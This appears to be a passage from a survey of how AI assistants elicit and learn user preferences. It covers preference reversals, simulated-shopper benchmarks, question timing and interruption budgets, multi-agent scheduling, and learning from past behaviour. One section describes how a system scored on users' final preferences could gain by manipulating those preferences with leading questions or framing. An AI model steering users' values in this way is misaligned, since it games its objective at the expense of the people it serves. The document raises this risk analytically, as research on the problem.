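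In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that people often have no well-defined preferences because they can process only so much information. Instead, people construct preferences using whatever strategy suits the task. A traveller facing thirty flights might rule out those above $500 and take the shortest of the rest. With only three flights, the same traveller might weigh fare against duration and choose one that costs $550.

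### One pair of bets, two answers

The best-known evidence comes from *preference reversals*, in which people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets was:

| | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
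|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 in 12) | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 in 12) | 5 chips (10 in 12) | +9 chips |

When players chose between the safer bet and the long shot, they picked each about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

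If players had based their answers on a fixed utility function, they would have set a higher price on the bet they chose. According to Slovic, people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough, so starting from 79 chips leads to a much higher price than starting from 12. When choosing between bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were items such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, which suggests that asking about dollars makes people focus on dollars.

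A reversal can cost money. Suppose a player values the long shot at 16 chips and the safer bet at 8, but prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. An experimenter could sell the player the long shot for 16 chips, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8. The player would be 8 chips poorer without having played either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that players who stuck to their inconsistent answers could be exploited this way.

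Preference reversals also occur without gambles. In one study, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make them equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they have to make them equal. The standard gamble also requires people to make two options equal, so it may give a different utility function from a series of comparisons.

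This is a bigger problem than the random mistakes that elicitation methods usually allow for. Asking more questions can average out careless answers, but not a bias caused by the form of the question. After ten pricing questions, a Bayesian system could assign a high probability to a player preferring the long shot, and after ten choice questions it could assign an equally high probability to the opposite. A system that mixed the two formats would at least detect the conflict.

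### Which preferences are stable?

Economists tried hard to explain away or eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible explanations that would have made the effect irrelevant to economics, one being that people behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment. They controlled for these and still found reversals. Two later teams did eliminate them, in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. So people can learn to answer consistently, but they get very little practice at rare decisions such as booking a honeymoon.

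Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of product, and that these preferences settle with experience. In their example, an expectant father doesn't know whether a heavy pushchair is better because it is stable or worse because it is hard to steer, while a mother who has owned a heavy one is certain she wants a light one.

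To find out which experience matters, they had 84 students consider unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the points earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, and others chose between pairs. Preferences became stable fastest among students whose choices involved real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points. Two further studies found that making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also increased stability. This suggests that a well-chosen comparison both measures a preference and gives the user practice in forming one. However, a stable preference isn't necessarily a good one, and findings about annoying noises may not apply to choosing a pushchair.

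Fischhoff (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, adds that people work out specific preferences from more basic values. A traveller may be sure that they hate being late and can't spend more than $600, but have no view on whether a 50-minute connection in Frankfurt is acceptable. An assistant is therefore safest relying on firm limits, basic aims and choices the user has made many times. It should put less trust in an answer about an unfamiliar trade-off, even if the user gives it without hesitation.

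### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues at Stanford turned part of this idea into a model of the user called CoPref, published in June 2026. A shopper starts out aware of only some of the features that will matter to them. CoPref borrows three categories from economics to describe what the shopper needs before they can form a preference about each of the others:

| Kind of feature | Example | What the shopper needs |
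|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question |
| Experience | How formal a sweater looks | Examples to react to |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person saw questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and shoulder style. They could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help on at least one question. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had requested, and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature often fell into different categories for different people, so a designer can't label each feature in the catalogue once for everyone.

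These percentages show that people could state preferences after getting help, but not that they would have kept to those preferences in a shop. They may also understate how useful the help was, because the researchers counted only stated preferences as successes. Someone who learns what a raglan shoulder is and decides that it doesn't matter has also settled the question. The sample was small, young and recruited by word of mouth.

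### How models did with uncertain shoppers

The CoShop benchmark puts language models in conversation with simulated CoPref shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper's target is an item that a real customer bought, read or rated highly. The model has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, judging only by the features they have become aware of. The model succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

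Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse when it had to converse than when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start. Saracay and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, in which the shopper could answer a question about any feature. The averages in this table's middle row are calculated from their results by domain:

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Clothes | Films | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
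| All preferences given | 98% | 92% | 93% | 94.3% |
| Shopper can answer any question | 70% | 51% | 33% | 51.3% |
| Shopper may need examples or explanations | 37% | 35% | 11% | 27.6% |

About two-thirds of the fall therefore occurred even with shoppers who knew exactly what they wanted. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because a film could have almost 90 relevant features and a shopper revealed at most five per turn. The remaining third came from shoppers' need for examples and explanations, but on films, GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-120b did slightly better with shoppers who needed this help.

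The highest result from any of the five models in any domain was 56%, which GPT-5.2 reached on clothes. None of the models explained technical features unprompted, although their instructions summarised the three categories. Instead, they asked questions and showed examples, often describing an item only by the features the shopper had already mentioned. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm things they had already said. For example, it asked one shopper who wanted a plain black T-shirt whether they were "still set on" a crew neck, short sleeves, no pocket and no hood.

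Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones raised the share of features that shoppers were aware of from 44% to 61%, and raised success from 36% to 46%. Simulated shoppers who knew all their preferences and saw complete descriptions also chose better than the assistants did when ranking the items themselves.

The exact scores deserve less weight than this pattern. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, played the shoppers and also identified which features each message referred to, but it was right for only 74% of questions. A formula based on past purchases sorted the features into categories, sometimes oddly. For example, it classified the author's name as something all 100 readers needed explained before they could have a preference about it, though real readers often start with the author. The models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026, and a newer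 model might explain more without prompting.

CoPref simplifies the assistant's task by assuming that one suitable example or explanation is always enough to make a shopper aware of a preference, and that shoppers never change their minds. The target item also stays fixed and determines a shopper's preferences before the shopper is aware of them, so the assistant can fail to reveal those preferences but can't change them.

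### Discovering a preference or creating one

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discovering a preference from constructing it. Its simulated users start out wanting something vague, which becomes more specific as they see possibilities. A user who asks for a poem about an animal might realise, after reading one about a dog, that they want the poem to be about a pet, and later that they want it to be about a cat. Asking "what type of pet?" too early doesn't help, because the user doesn't know yet.

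The researchers trained two small models, rewarding a reply for each new preference it helped the user discover and penalising excessive length. The best version of Qwen3-8B learned to alternate between offering several options and developing one of them. Simply telling a model to help users discover what they wanted had mixed results. Qwen offered concrete options and usually improved, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked questions the users couldn't answer and did worse.

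In a test with 75 people writing stories, poems or essays, 84% of those who used the trained Qwen rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. Each group had about 25 people, so that is a difference of one person. Some users said the trained model had "anticipated" their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming.

Participants genuinely reversed a preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations, which supports the assumption that preferences mostly get more specific within a short session. But we can't tell from this whether the assistant uncovered the story a participant was always going to like, because a different assistant might have led the same person to a different story with just as few reversals.

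### Planning when questions change the user

Boutilier's POMDP assumes that the user's utility function stays the same throughout the interview. Preference construction breaks this assumption. Simon et al. (2008) describe a substantial literature in which people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while making a decision. To allow for this, the system has to update its belief in two stages, first for the effect of the question and then for the answer:

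P′(u′) ∝ Pr(r | q, u′) · Σ T(u′ | u, q) · P(u)

The sum runs over the utility functions u that the user might have had before the question. T(u′ | u, q) is the probability that question q changes u into u′. If questions never change the user's utility function, T is 1 when u′ equals u and 0 otherwise, and the model reduces to Boutilier's.

POMDPs can represent questions that change what a user wants, because they allow actions to change the hidden state. But the transition function T is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe what a user would have wanted if the system had asked something else. Developers could give different questions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results, but this would reveal only average effects. The order of questions also matters when they can change preferences, so a planner can no longer save time by treating two orderings of the same questions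 as one plan.

Explanations create a new version of the problem that myopic systems face. Suppose a traveller has never heard of a self-transfer, in which the two legs are on separate tickets and the second airline owes nothing if the first flight is late. Avoiding one costs $80 more. Once they understood the risk, half of travellers would pay up to $200 to avoid it and the other half would pay nothing. Without further information, the software should book the more expensive flight, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 200 − 80 = $20. If the software could tell which group the traveller belonged to, it would book that flight only for those willing to pay $200, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 120 = $60.

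The software can't gain this extra $40 just by asking "Do you mind a self-transfer?", because the traveller can only guess. An explanation alone also gains nothing if the traveller doesn't react to it. If each step takes $5 worth of the traveller's time, explaining and then asking gains $30 after subtracting that time, but a system that scores each step separately will do neither. A simple remedy is to treat the explanation and the question as a single action.

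Deciding what the system should maximise is harder. In the three-flight example, software that learned each traveller's utility function would achieve $500 on average. But suppose a few leading questions could turn everyone into a u₂ traveller, whose best flight is worth $650. Software that measured success by the final utility function would then record $650, so it would score higher by changing travellers' preferences than by learning them. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, an online essay, raises the same concern that AI agents in general could manipulate the values they are supposed to maximise.

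Measuring success by the user's initial preferences would remove this incentive, but it would give no credit for telling a new hiker which boots are safe on wet rock. A compromise is to aim for what the user would want after hearing the relevant facts. Someone then has to decide which facts are relevant, and as the essay points out, making human values precise itself involves value judgments.

### When does helping become steering?

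An assistant can steer people by how it asks a question, without saying anything false. In an experiment Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer, but tended to put a higher price on the computer. Such reversals occurred in 41% of cases. A computer shop could therefore get the answer it prefers by asking customers for prices, and an environmental group could do so by asking them to choose.

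There may be no neutral question to use instead. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view of doctors who explain the options and then let the patient decide. MacLean argues that if the explanation helps create the patient's preference, the doctor is doing more than providing information. He wanted doctors to accept this role consciously and avoid dominating the patient, but offered no simple rules for doing so. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over users who start with no direction.

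Psychologists have tried to set standards for helping people form preferences. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic said that people who design surveys about environmental values should work as "architects" of a defensible view, not as archaeologists uncovering an existing one. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the metaphor with a "building code" of guidelines against common faults. They noted that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A shop that wants to forecast sales needs to know what people will pick in the usual conditions, even if they choose hastily, whereas an assistant helping someone decide should try to improve those conditions.

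An assistant can test whether its recommendation changes when it asks the question differently. It could ask about an important trade-off twice, once by having the user choose between options and once by having them name a price, and tell them if the answers conflict. It could also give the main drawback of whatever it suggests and show at least one serious alternative. Developers can check for steering across many users by randomising the order of questions. If asking about comfort before price makes people spend $60 more on average, the order is influencing what they buy. This result alone doesn't show which order is better, but a company that keeps the more profitable one without further checks is steering its customers.

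### Are utility functions the wrong target?

Some critics go further and say a system shouldn't look for a utility function at all. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that there may be nothing for people to maximise. On this view, people have many goals with no common scale, and they are right to act as problem solvers instead of maximisers.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) develops the objection for AI. It argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of the values behind them, that some values may not be comparable, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Utility theory also provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

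One reply is that a utility function can be useful even if nobody has one in their head. Gregory and colleagues recommended using multi-attribute utility theory, which scores options on several attributes and combines the scores, to help people build a considered view. Slovic adds that other ways of justifying a decision can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. A utility function used to help people build a view is a draft they can correct. This defence is weaker when a system infers the function and acts on it without showing it to the user.

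Role-based standards also leave much of the original problem, which is finding out what each user wants within the limits of the role. A good standard for travel assistants might forbid hidden commissions and require clear warnings about self-transfers, but it wouldn't determine whether a particular traveller should pay $120 to avoid changing planes. For familiar, low-stakes choices, a utility function is probably a good enough approximation of what the traveller wants.

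Incomparable values are the most serious difficulty for preference assessment methods. Suppose a traveller can't decide between visiting an ageing parent and taking a long-planned trip with friends. If the two were equal in value, a $20 discount on either would settle the matter. If even $300 off makes no difference, there is probably no nearby point of indifference for more questions to find. Regret-based systems already keep a set of possible utility functions, but they assume that only one is correct and keep asking questions to narrow the set. In this case, the assistant should stop asking, set out what each option offers, and leave the decision to the traveller.

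## When should a system ask, and how often?

How much a question disrupts a user depends on when the system asks it. A traveller comparing flights may welcome a question about connections, but the same question during a meeting could take more attention than it is worth. Assistants that act on their own initiative also have to decide whether to raise a matter at all.

### Act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) described a system that chooses between providing a service, asking the user about it and doing nothing. The system estimates the probability that the user wants the service, works out the expected utility of each option and picks the highest.

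Suppose an assistant reads a message from its user's colleague, who suggests meeting in Lisbon on Friday. The assistant could reserve a refundable flight, ask the user whether to reserve one, or do nothing. If the user wants the flight, reserving it saves them $20 worth of time. An unwanted reservation takes them $30 worth of time to notice and cancel. Answering the question takes $5 worth of attention either way.

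| | Traveller wants a flight | Traveller doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | $20 | −$30 |
| Ask first | $15 | −$5 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

The expected utility is 50p − 30 for reserving, 20p − 5 for asking and 0 for doing nothing. The assistant should therefore do nothing if p is below 0.25, ask if p is between 0.25 and 0.83, and reserve the flight if p is above 0.83. This is the usual comparison of EVOI with query cost, applied to one yes/no question. The EVOI peaks at $12, when p is 0.6.

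The two thresholds depend on the cost of interrupting the traveller and the cost of an unwanted ticket. If the traveller is in a meeting and an interruption costs $10, the assistant should ask only when p is between 0.50 and 0.67. If an interruption costs more than $12, it should never ask. If the ticket is non-refundable and an unwanted one costs $300, a $5 question is worth asking until the assistant is 98% sure. If the meeting ends in half an hour and the fare is unlikely to change by then, the assistant may be able to wait and ask at a cost of $5 instead of $10.

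Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, a program that read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut waited, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to check. If it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. It waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because users took longer to read them, and withdrew a question if the user didn't answer. Users could set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. The paper describes this design but doesn't measure how much it helped.

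### What makes questions tiring

The number of questions people will tolerate varies. In the image study described earlier, people could answer up to 15 questions but stopped after about three with one assistant and five with the other. Those participants had set time aside for the task, whereas an agent working in the background interrupts people who are doing something else. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 study in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task, and a 2008 study that measured how hard it is to recover from a badly timed one.

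The content of the questions matters as well as their number. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. When one conversation had more questions, they judged its questions more burdensome 91% of the time, but the whole conversation more tiring only 63% of the time.

In the half of the pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one whose questions were less useful more tiring 74% of the time. Total question length predicted their judgments little better than chance (57%). This suggests that people mind pointless questions more than long ones, although the two annotators were reading other people's conversations and might react differently to being interrupted themselves.

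Zhang and colleagues therefore charge for each question as follows:

attention cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model scores the last two terms from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, the agent could look up the answer, the task doesn't need it, or the user can't supply it. Asking a customer to confirm their only order might score 0.2 for effort and 0.8 for avoidability, for a total of 2.0. Asking which replacement they would accept might score 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 1.3.

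### Limiting the number of questions

The simplest way to protect users is an *interruption budget*, a fixed limit on the number of questions per task. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of one, two and three questions with eight language models on 382 customer-service and shopping tasks. The simulated customers gave details only when asked. The limit didn't apply to identity checks or to confirmations that company policy required. The averages below are partly calculated from the reported changes:

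| Limit | Attention cost, compared with no limit | Task score (0–100) | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49.4 | 100% |
| Three questions | 64% | 46.6 | 80% |
| Two questions | 48% | 45.4 | 71% |
| One question | 27% | 42.3 | 49% |

Limiting agents to one question removed half of what questions had added to their score. They still kept 86% of the score because they would have scored about 35 without asking anything.

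Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the user values their attention. The questions agents asked beyond a limit of three added 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention is better off with the limit.

A firm limit worked better than the softer alternatives. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%, and having them ask only when a question's estimated information gain exceeded a threshold didn't reduce it at all. Under the same budget, three GPT models using this threshold rule scored 4.6 points lower than ordinary agents at the same attention cost. This is evidence against one way of weighing a question's benefit against the attention it requires, not against the approach in general. Information gain also doesn't account for whether an answer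 affects the outcome.

Agents used their budget better when a second call to the same model reviewed each question against a record of what the customer had said and what the agent had found. The review reduced attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the score only slightly. It removed 20% of the least useful questions but only 5% of the most useful ones. Without the record, the review removed good and bad questions alike.

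The right question budget also varies by model. With no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per task on telephone and internet support and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If a unit of attention is worth three points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

The agents also learned too little. Even with no limit on questions, they discovered only 31% of the roughly seven requirements left out of each shopping task. On a separate set of research tasks, in which the user held between 2 and 20 missing clues, limiting agents to between one and eight questions reduced the burden on the user's attention by only 16% and lowered the score by 3.1 points. A small fixed limit suits routine requests with few unknowns. When a task depends on many details only the user knows, the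 system should instead compare each question's benefit with its burden on the user, as Horvitz proposed.

### When an answer comes too late

Agents can now work for dozens or hundreds of steps on one request, and an answer loses value once the agent has done work that depends on it. Gulati and colleagues put a ceiling on that value:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment)

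Commitment is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If an answer was worth $100 at the start and 60% of the work has depended on it, the answer is now worth at most $40. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it partway through, without waiting for the agent to ask. They ran four models more than 6,000 times in all. For two of their three benchmarks, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data or files to use.

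| When the information arrived | Tool use: goal | Tool use: input | Code repair: goal | Code repair: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

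On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early helped almost as much as knowing it from the start, but most of that benefit was gone by the 30% mark. In one example, a user wanted a CSV file for a spreadsheet, but the agents produced JSON, a format meant for programs. Agents that learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV often had to discard work. Never supplying the input lowered performance less than never supplying the goal (by 0.24 instead of 0.40), perhaps because agents could sometimes find the right table by exploring the database.

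According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. The code-repair results contradict this, since even information that arrived 90% of the way through was better than none. This may be because an agent can rewrite code, so fewer of its actions are final. Each figure comes from only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence.

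An agent should probably check what the user wants before it starts, especially if mistakes are hard to reverse. It can look for missing data itself before asking.

The models tested did not do this. In a further 300 sessions of simulated office work, the instructions warned that information might be missing and told the model to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. However, the tasks on this benchmark were so hard that agents usually failed anyway, so information about the goal made no reliable difference even when it arrived early. Late questions were therefore probably not the main obstacle.

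### Several agents, one person

A person who runs several agents may receive questions from all of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites usage data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which show people running several agents at once and stepping in when one needs clarification or correction. It also cites an internal study at Anthropic, where employees developed tools to sort competing requests from agents. At the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, AI customer-service agents pass cases to people according to thresholds that the company can adjust when staff are short. In Horvitz's terms, the cost of an interruption is higher when staff are short, so the agent should need a stronger reason to ask.

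In Wang and colleagues' model, each agent has one task with one missing requirement. Each period, the agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is free only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The model penalizes delays, searches, questions and answers.

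One result is that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. Suppose each period of delay, each question sent and each answer costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The search has a 50% chance of finding the requirement, and the person is free half the time. The expected total costs, with the first row calculated from the model, are:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
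| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An assistant planning a trip might need to know the hotel budget, which may be in an old email. If it still has to collect room prices, it can ask the person and collect them while it waits. If everything else is finished, it should check the email before asking. The agent with work left is more likely to need an answer from the person (75% instead of 50%) even though it is following the most efficient plan, so counting questions is a poor way to judge an agent.

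An agent also can't work out the priority of its own question without knowing about the others. In Wang and colleagues' example, the answer to an urgent question has a 75% chance of being in the records, and the answer to a less urgent one probably isn't there. If these are the only two questions, the person should answer the urgent one. If there is also a minor question that only the person can answer, the person should answer the less urgent of the original two while the agent with the urgent question searches the records. That search will probably succeed, which leaves the person free for the minor question.

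Finding the best plan takes too much computation when there are many tasks. Wang and colleagues approximate it by solving each task alone and each pair of tasks together. A pair's loss minus the losses of its two tasks alone is the loss caused by sharing the person's attention. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for answers, each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is free half the time. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a loss of 2.

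On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's average cost was 0.07% higher than the best plan's. Its cost was 18% lower than that of a rule that always asked, and 29% lower than that of one that searched once before asking. A version that ignored the cost of sharing did about 1% worse than the full method on these small sets, but 12% worse with 48 tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. When the person was free a quarter of the time and searches were resource-intensive, the full method saved an average of 11% compared with the version that ignored sharing, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always free, the full method saved little or nothing. The agents read every document correctly, and in the model they can't act on a guess and fix mistakes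 later. Real assistants constantly act on guesses and correct them, which is often more efficient than asking.

### What current models do by default

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested how often agents ask when nobody tells them to. A language model played 44 invented people, including experts, students and retired people, who each described tasks in their own words. They often left out requirements or added new ones. Nine models then carried out the tasks in a web browser and could ask up to five times. The table shows the share of cases in which each model asked at least one question:

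| Model | Finding information | Taking actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Models asked least on the information tasks, where users left out the most. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% about one the user had already stated, and 23% about neither.

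Some of the 53% may have been worthwhile. On action tasks where the user wanted to review something first, models asked 78% of the time, mostly for confirmation. Checking a stated detail before sending an offer or paying for a room can be sensible, for the same reason that the assistant in the Lisbon example should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

Simply requiring a model to ask questions didn't help. Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. The share of requirements it met for the invented users went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On action tasks with complete instructions, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered the unnecessary questions with new constraints.

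This is partly a flaw in the simulation. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so the agent failed each time. It passed when it received the original instructions and didn't ask. A real person might also give a wrong date, but the benchmark can't show how often that would happen.

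The models' failure to ask questions also explains only part of their poor results. They met 69% of requirements when they received the original instructions and 44% when the invented users made the request. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had tried to do what the user said but got something wrong. In just 17%, the user had never mentioned any of the missed requirements.

### Does asking improve the answer?

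Asking can make an answer worse even when the user's replies are accurate. In *PREFDISCO*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models problems from ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Each simulated user had preferences about the explanation, such as how much technical language it should contain. The models had up to five turns to ask about these preferences. The researchers compared the answer each model then wrote with a generic answer and with one written by a model given all the preferences.

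In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29%), the answer the model wrote after asking questions matched the user's preferences less well than the generic answer. The researchers suggest that the models overcorrected, changing parts of the answer that were already acceptable. Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to match preferences better.

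But asking more questions doesn't always help. When the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more improved the match on social and common-sense problems but worsened it on mathematics and science.

Answers also became less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of the problems when they ignored preferences, 61.8% when they received the preferences in advance, and 60.1% when they had to ask. About two-thirds of the drop therefore came from trying to follow preferences while solving the problem, not from the conversation. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may manage both better. For problems with a single correct answer, an assistant could also solve the problem first and then ask how to explain it.

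## Can a system learn preferences over repeated use?

In the examples so far, an answer could improve only one decision, but a system can reuse the answer when the same person returns. Suppose asking a question makes the user worse off by 5, and the answer improves every booking by 1, starting with the current one. The net effect is a loss of 4 if the user makes one booking, but a gain of 1 over six bookings and 7 over twelve. A system that considers only the current booking will never ask, because the loss of 5 always exceeds the gain of 1.

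Waiting to ask reduces the benefit. If the user makes twelve bookings and the system asks just before the sixth, seven bookings remain and asking gains only 2. If the system waits until just before the ninth, asking is no longer worthwhile.

The system rarely knows how many bookings to expect. If the user has a 90% chance of returning after each one, the expected number is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so asking the question yields a net gain of 5 on average. Suppose there is also a 10% chance between bookings that the user's taste changes and the answer becomes useless. The chance that the user returns and the answer still applies is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The expected total benefit falls to 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.3, which leaves a net gain of only 0.3.

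Asking a question is also less useful if the system would soon learn the answer anyway. If the user's choices would reveal the preference after three bookings, asking now improves only those three, and the system should learn from those choices instead.

### Learning without asking

The usual way to learn from past behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a utility function that would explain what a person did. This method assumes that the person acted optimally or nearly so, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a traveller keeps paying $120 extra for direct flights, for example, the system infers that avoiding a connection is worth at least $120 to them.

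People have habits they regret. A traveller who always books the cheap 6 a.m. flight and hates it every time leaves the same record as one who likes early starts. In a 2020 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the researcher Rohin Shah discussed an extreme case, in which someone who pursues their preferences perfectly behaves exactly like someone with the opposite preferences who always makes the worst possible choice. Shah agreed that you can't tell the two apart from their behaviour without further assumptions. A system therefore needs a model of people's mistakes, or other evidence such as a complaint after the flight. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, proposes an assistant that accounts for the user's biases but only gives advice, so the user still decides.

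People may also still be learning what they like while the system observes their choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) simulated people who learned by trying different options. An assistant that accounted for this learning improved results for most of them. One that assumed they already knew their preferences, apart from occasional slips, could leave them worse off than with no assistant.

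Records of behaviour also show only the choices people were able to make. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) gives the example of electricity that gets cheaper at night. A sleeping user can't respond to the lower price, so the records won't show how much they would have changed the temperature to save money.

Shared accounts cause a different error. Suppose one partner always books aisle seats and the other always books window seats. A system that treats them as one person will find an even split and infer that seats don't matter, although both partners care. If the system asks who is travelling, it can learn each partner's preference from their bookings without asking about seats.

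*Collaborative filtering* fills gaps in what a system knows about a user with data from people who made similar choices in the past. If 80 of the 100 users most similar to a new traveller paid for early hotel check-in, the system can start with an 80% probability that this traveller wants it too. This is most useful when the system knows little about someone. But the prediction will be wrong for about one in five such travellers, and it can't reveal personal facts such as this month's budget, so it works best as a prior that later answers can correct. Perrault and Boutilier cite a 2010 method by Edwin Bonilla and colleagues that combines data from many users with questions chosen by EVOI.

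The third source is stored memory, such as a log of past events or notes from earlier conversations. A note that a user wants hotels near the conference centre may be accurate for work trips but useless for a honeymoon. Memories also go out of date. If a traveller chose window seats on 20 flights and then aisle seats on the next 10, counting every flight equally favours window seats two to one. If the system instead gives each flight 10% less weight than the one after it, aisle seats get 68% of the weight.

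Discounting old choices faster can make the system overreact to a few recent ones. If each choice lost 30% of its weight with every later flight, three aisle seats in a row would outweigh the 20 window seats, even if the traveller chose the aisle only to sit beside a child. When old and recent choices differ, the system should probably ask the traveller, since the answer will apply to many flights.

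### How current agents use a long history

iPrefBench, the simulated iPhone benchmark described in the first section, tests this choice between memory and asking. Its designers labelled every missing detail as either recoverable from the user's history or known only to the user. Ning and colleagues then measured what share of the user-only details each agent asked about. By default, none of the seven agents exceeded 44.3%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash managed 10.6%. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' requests were unnecessary, because they repeated an earlier request or sought something irrelevant or already in the history.

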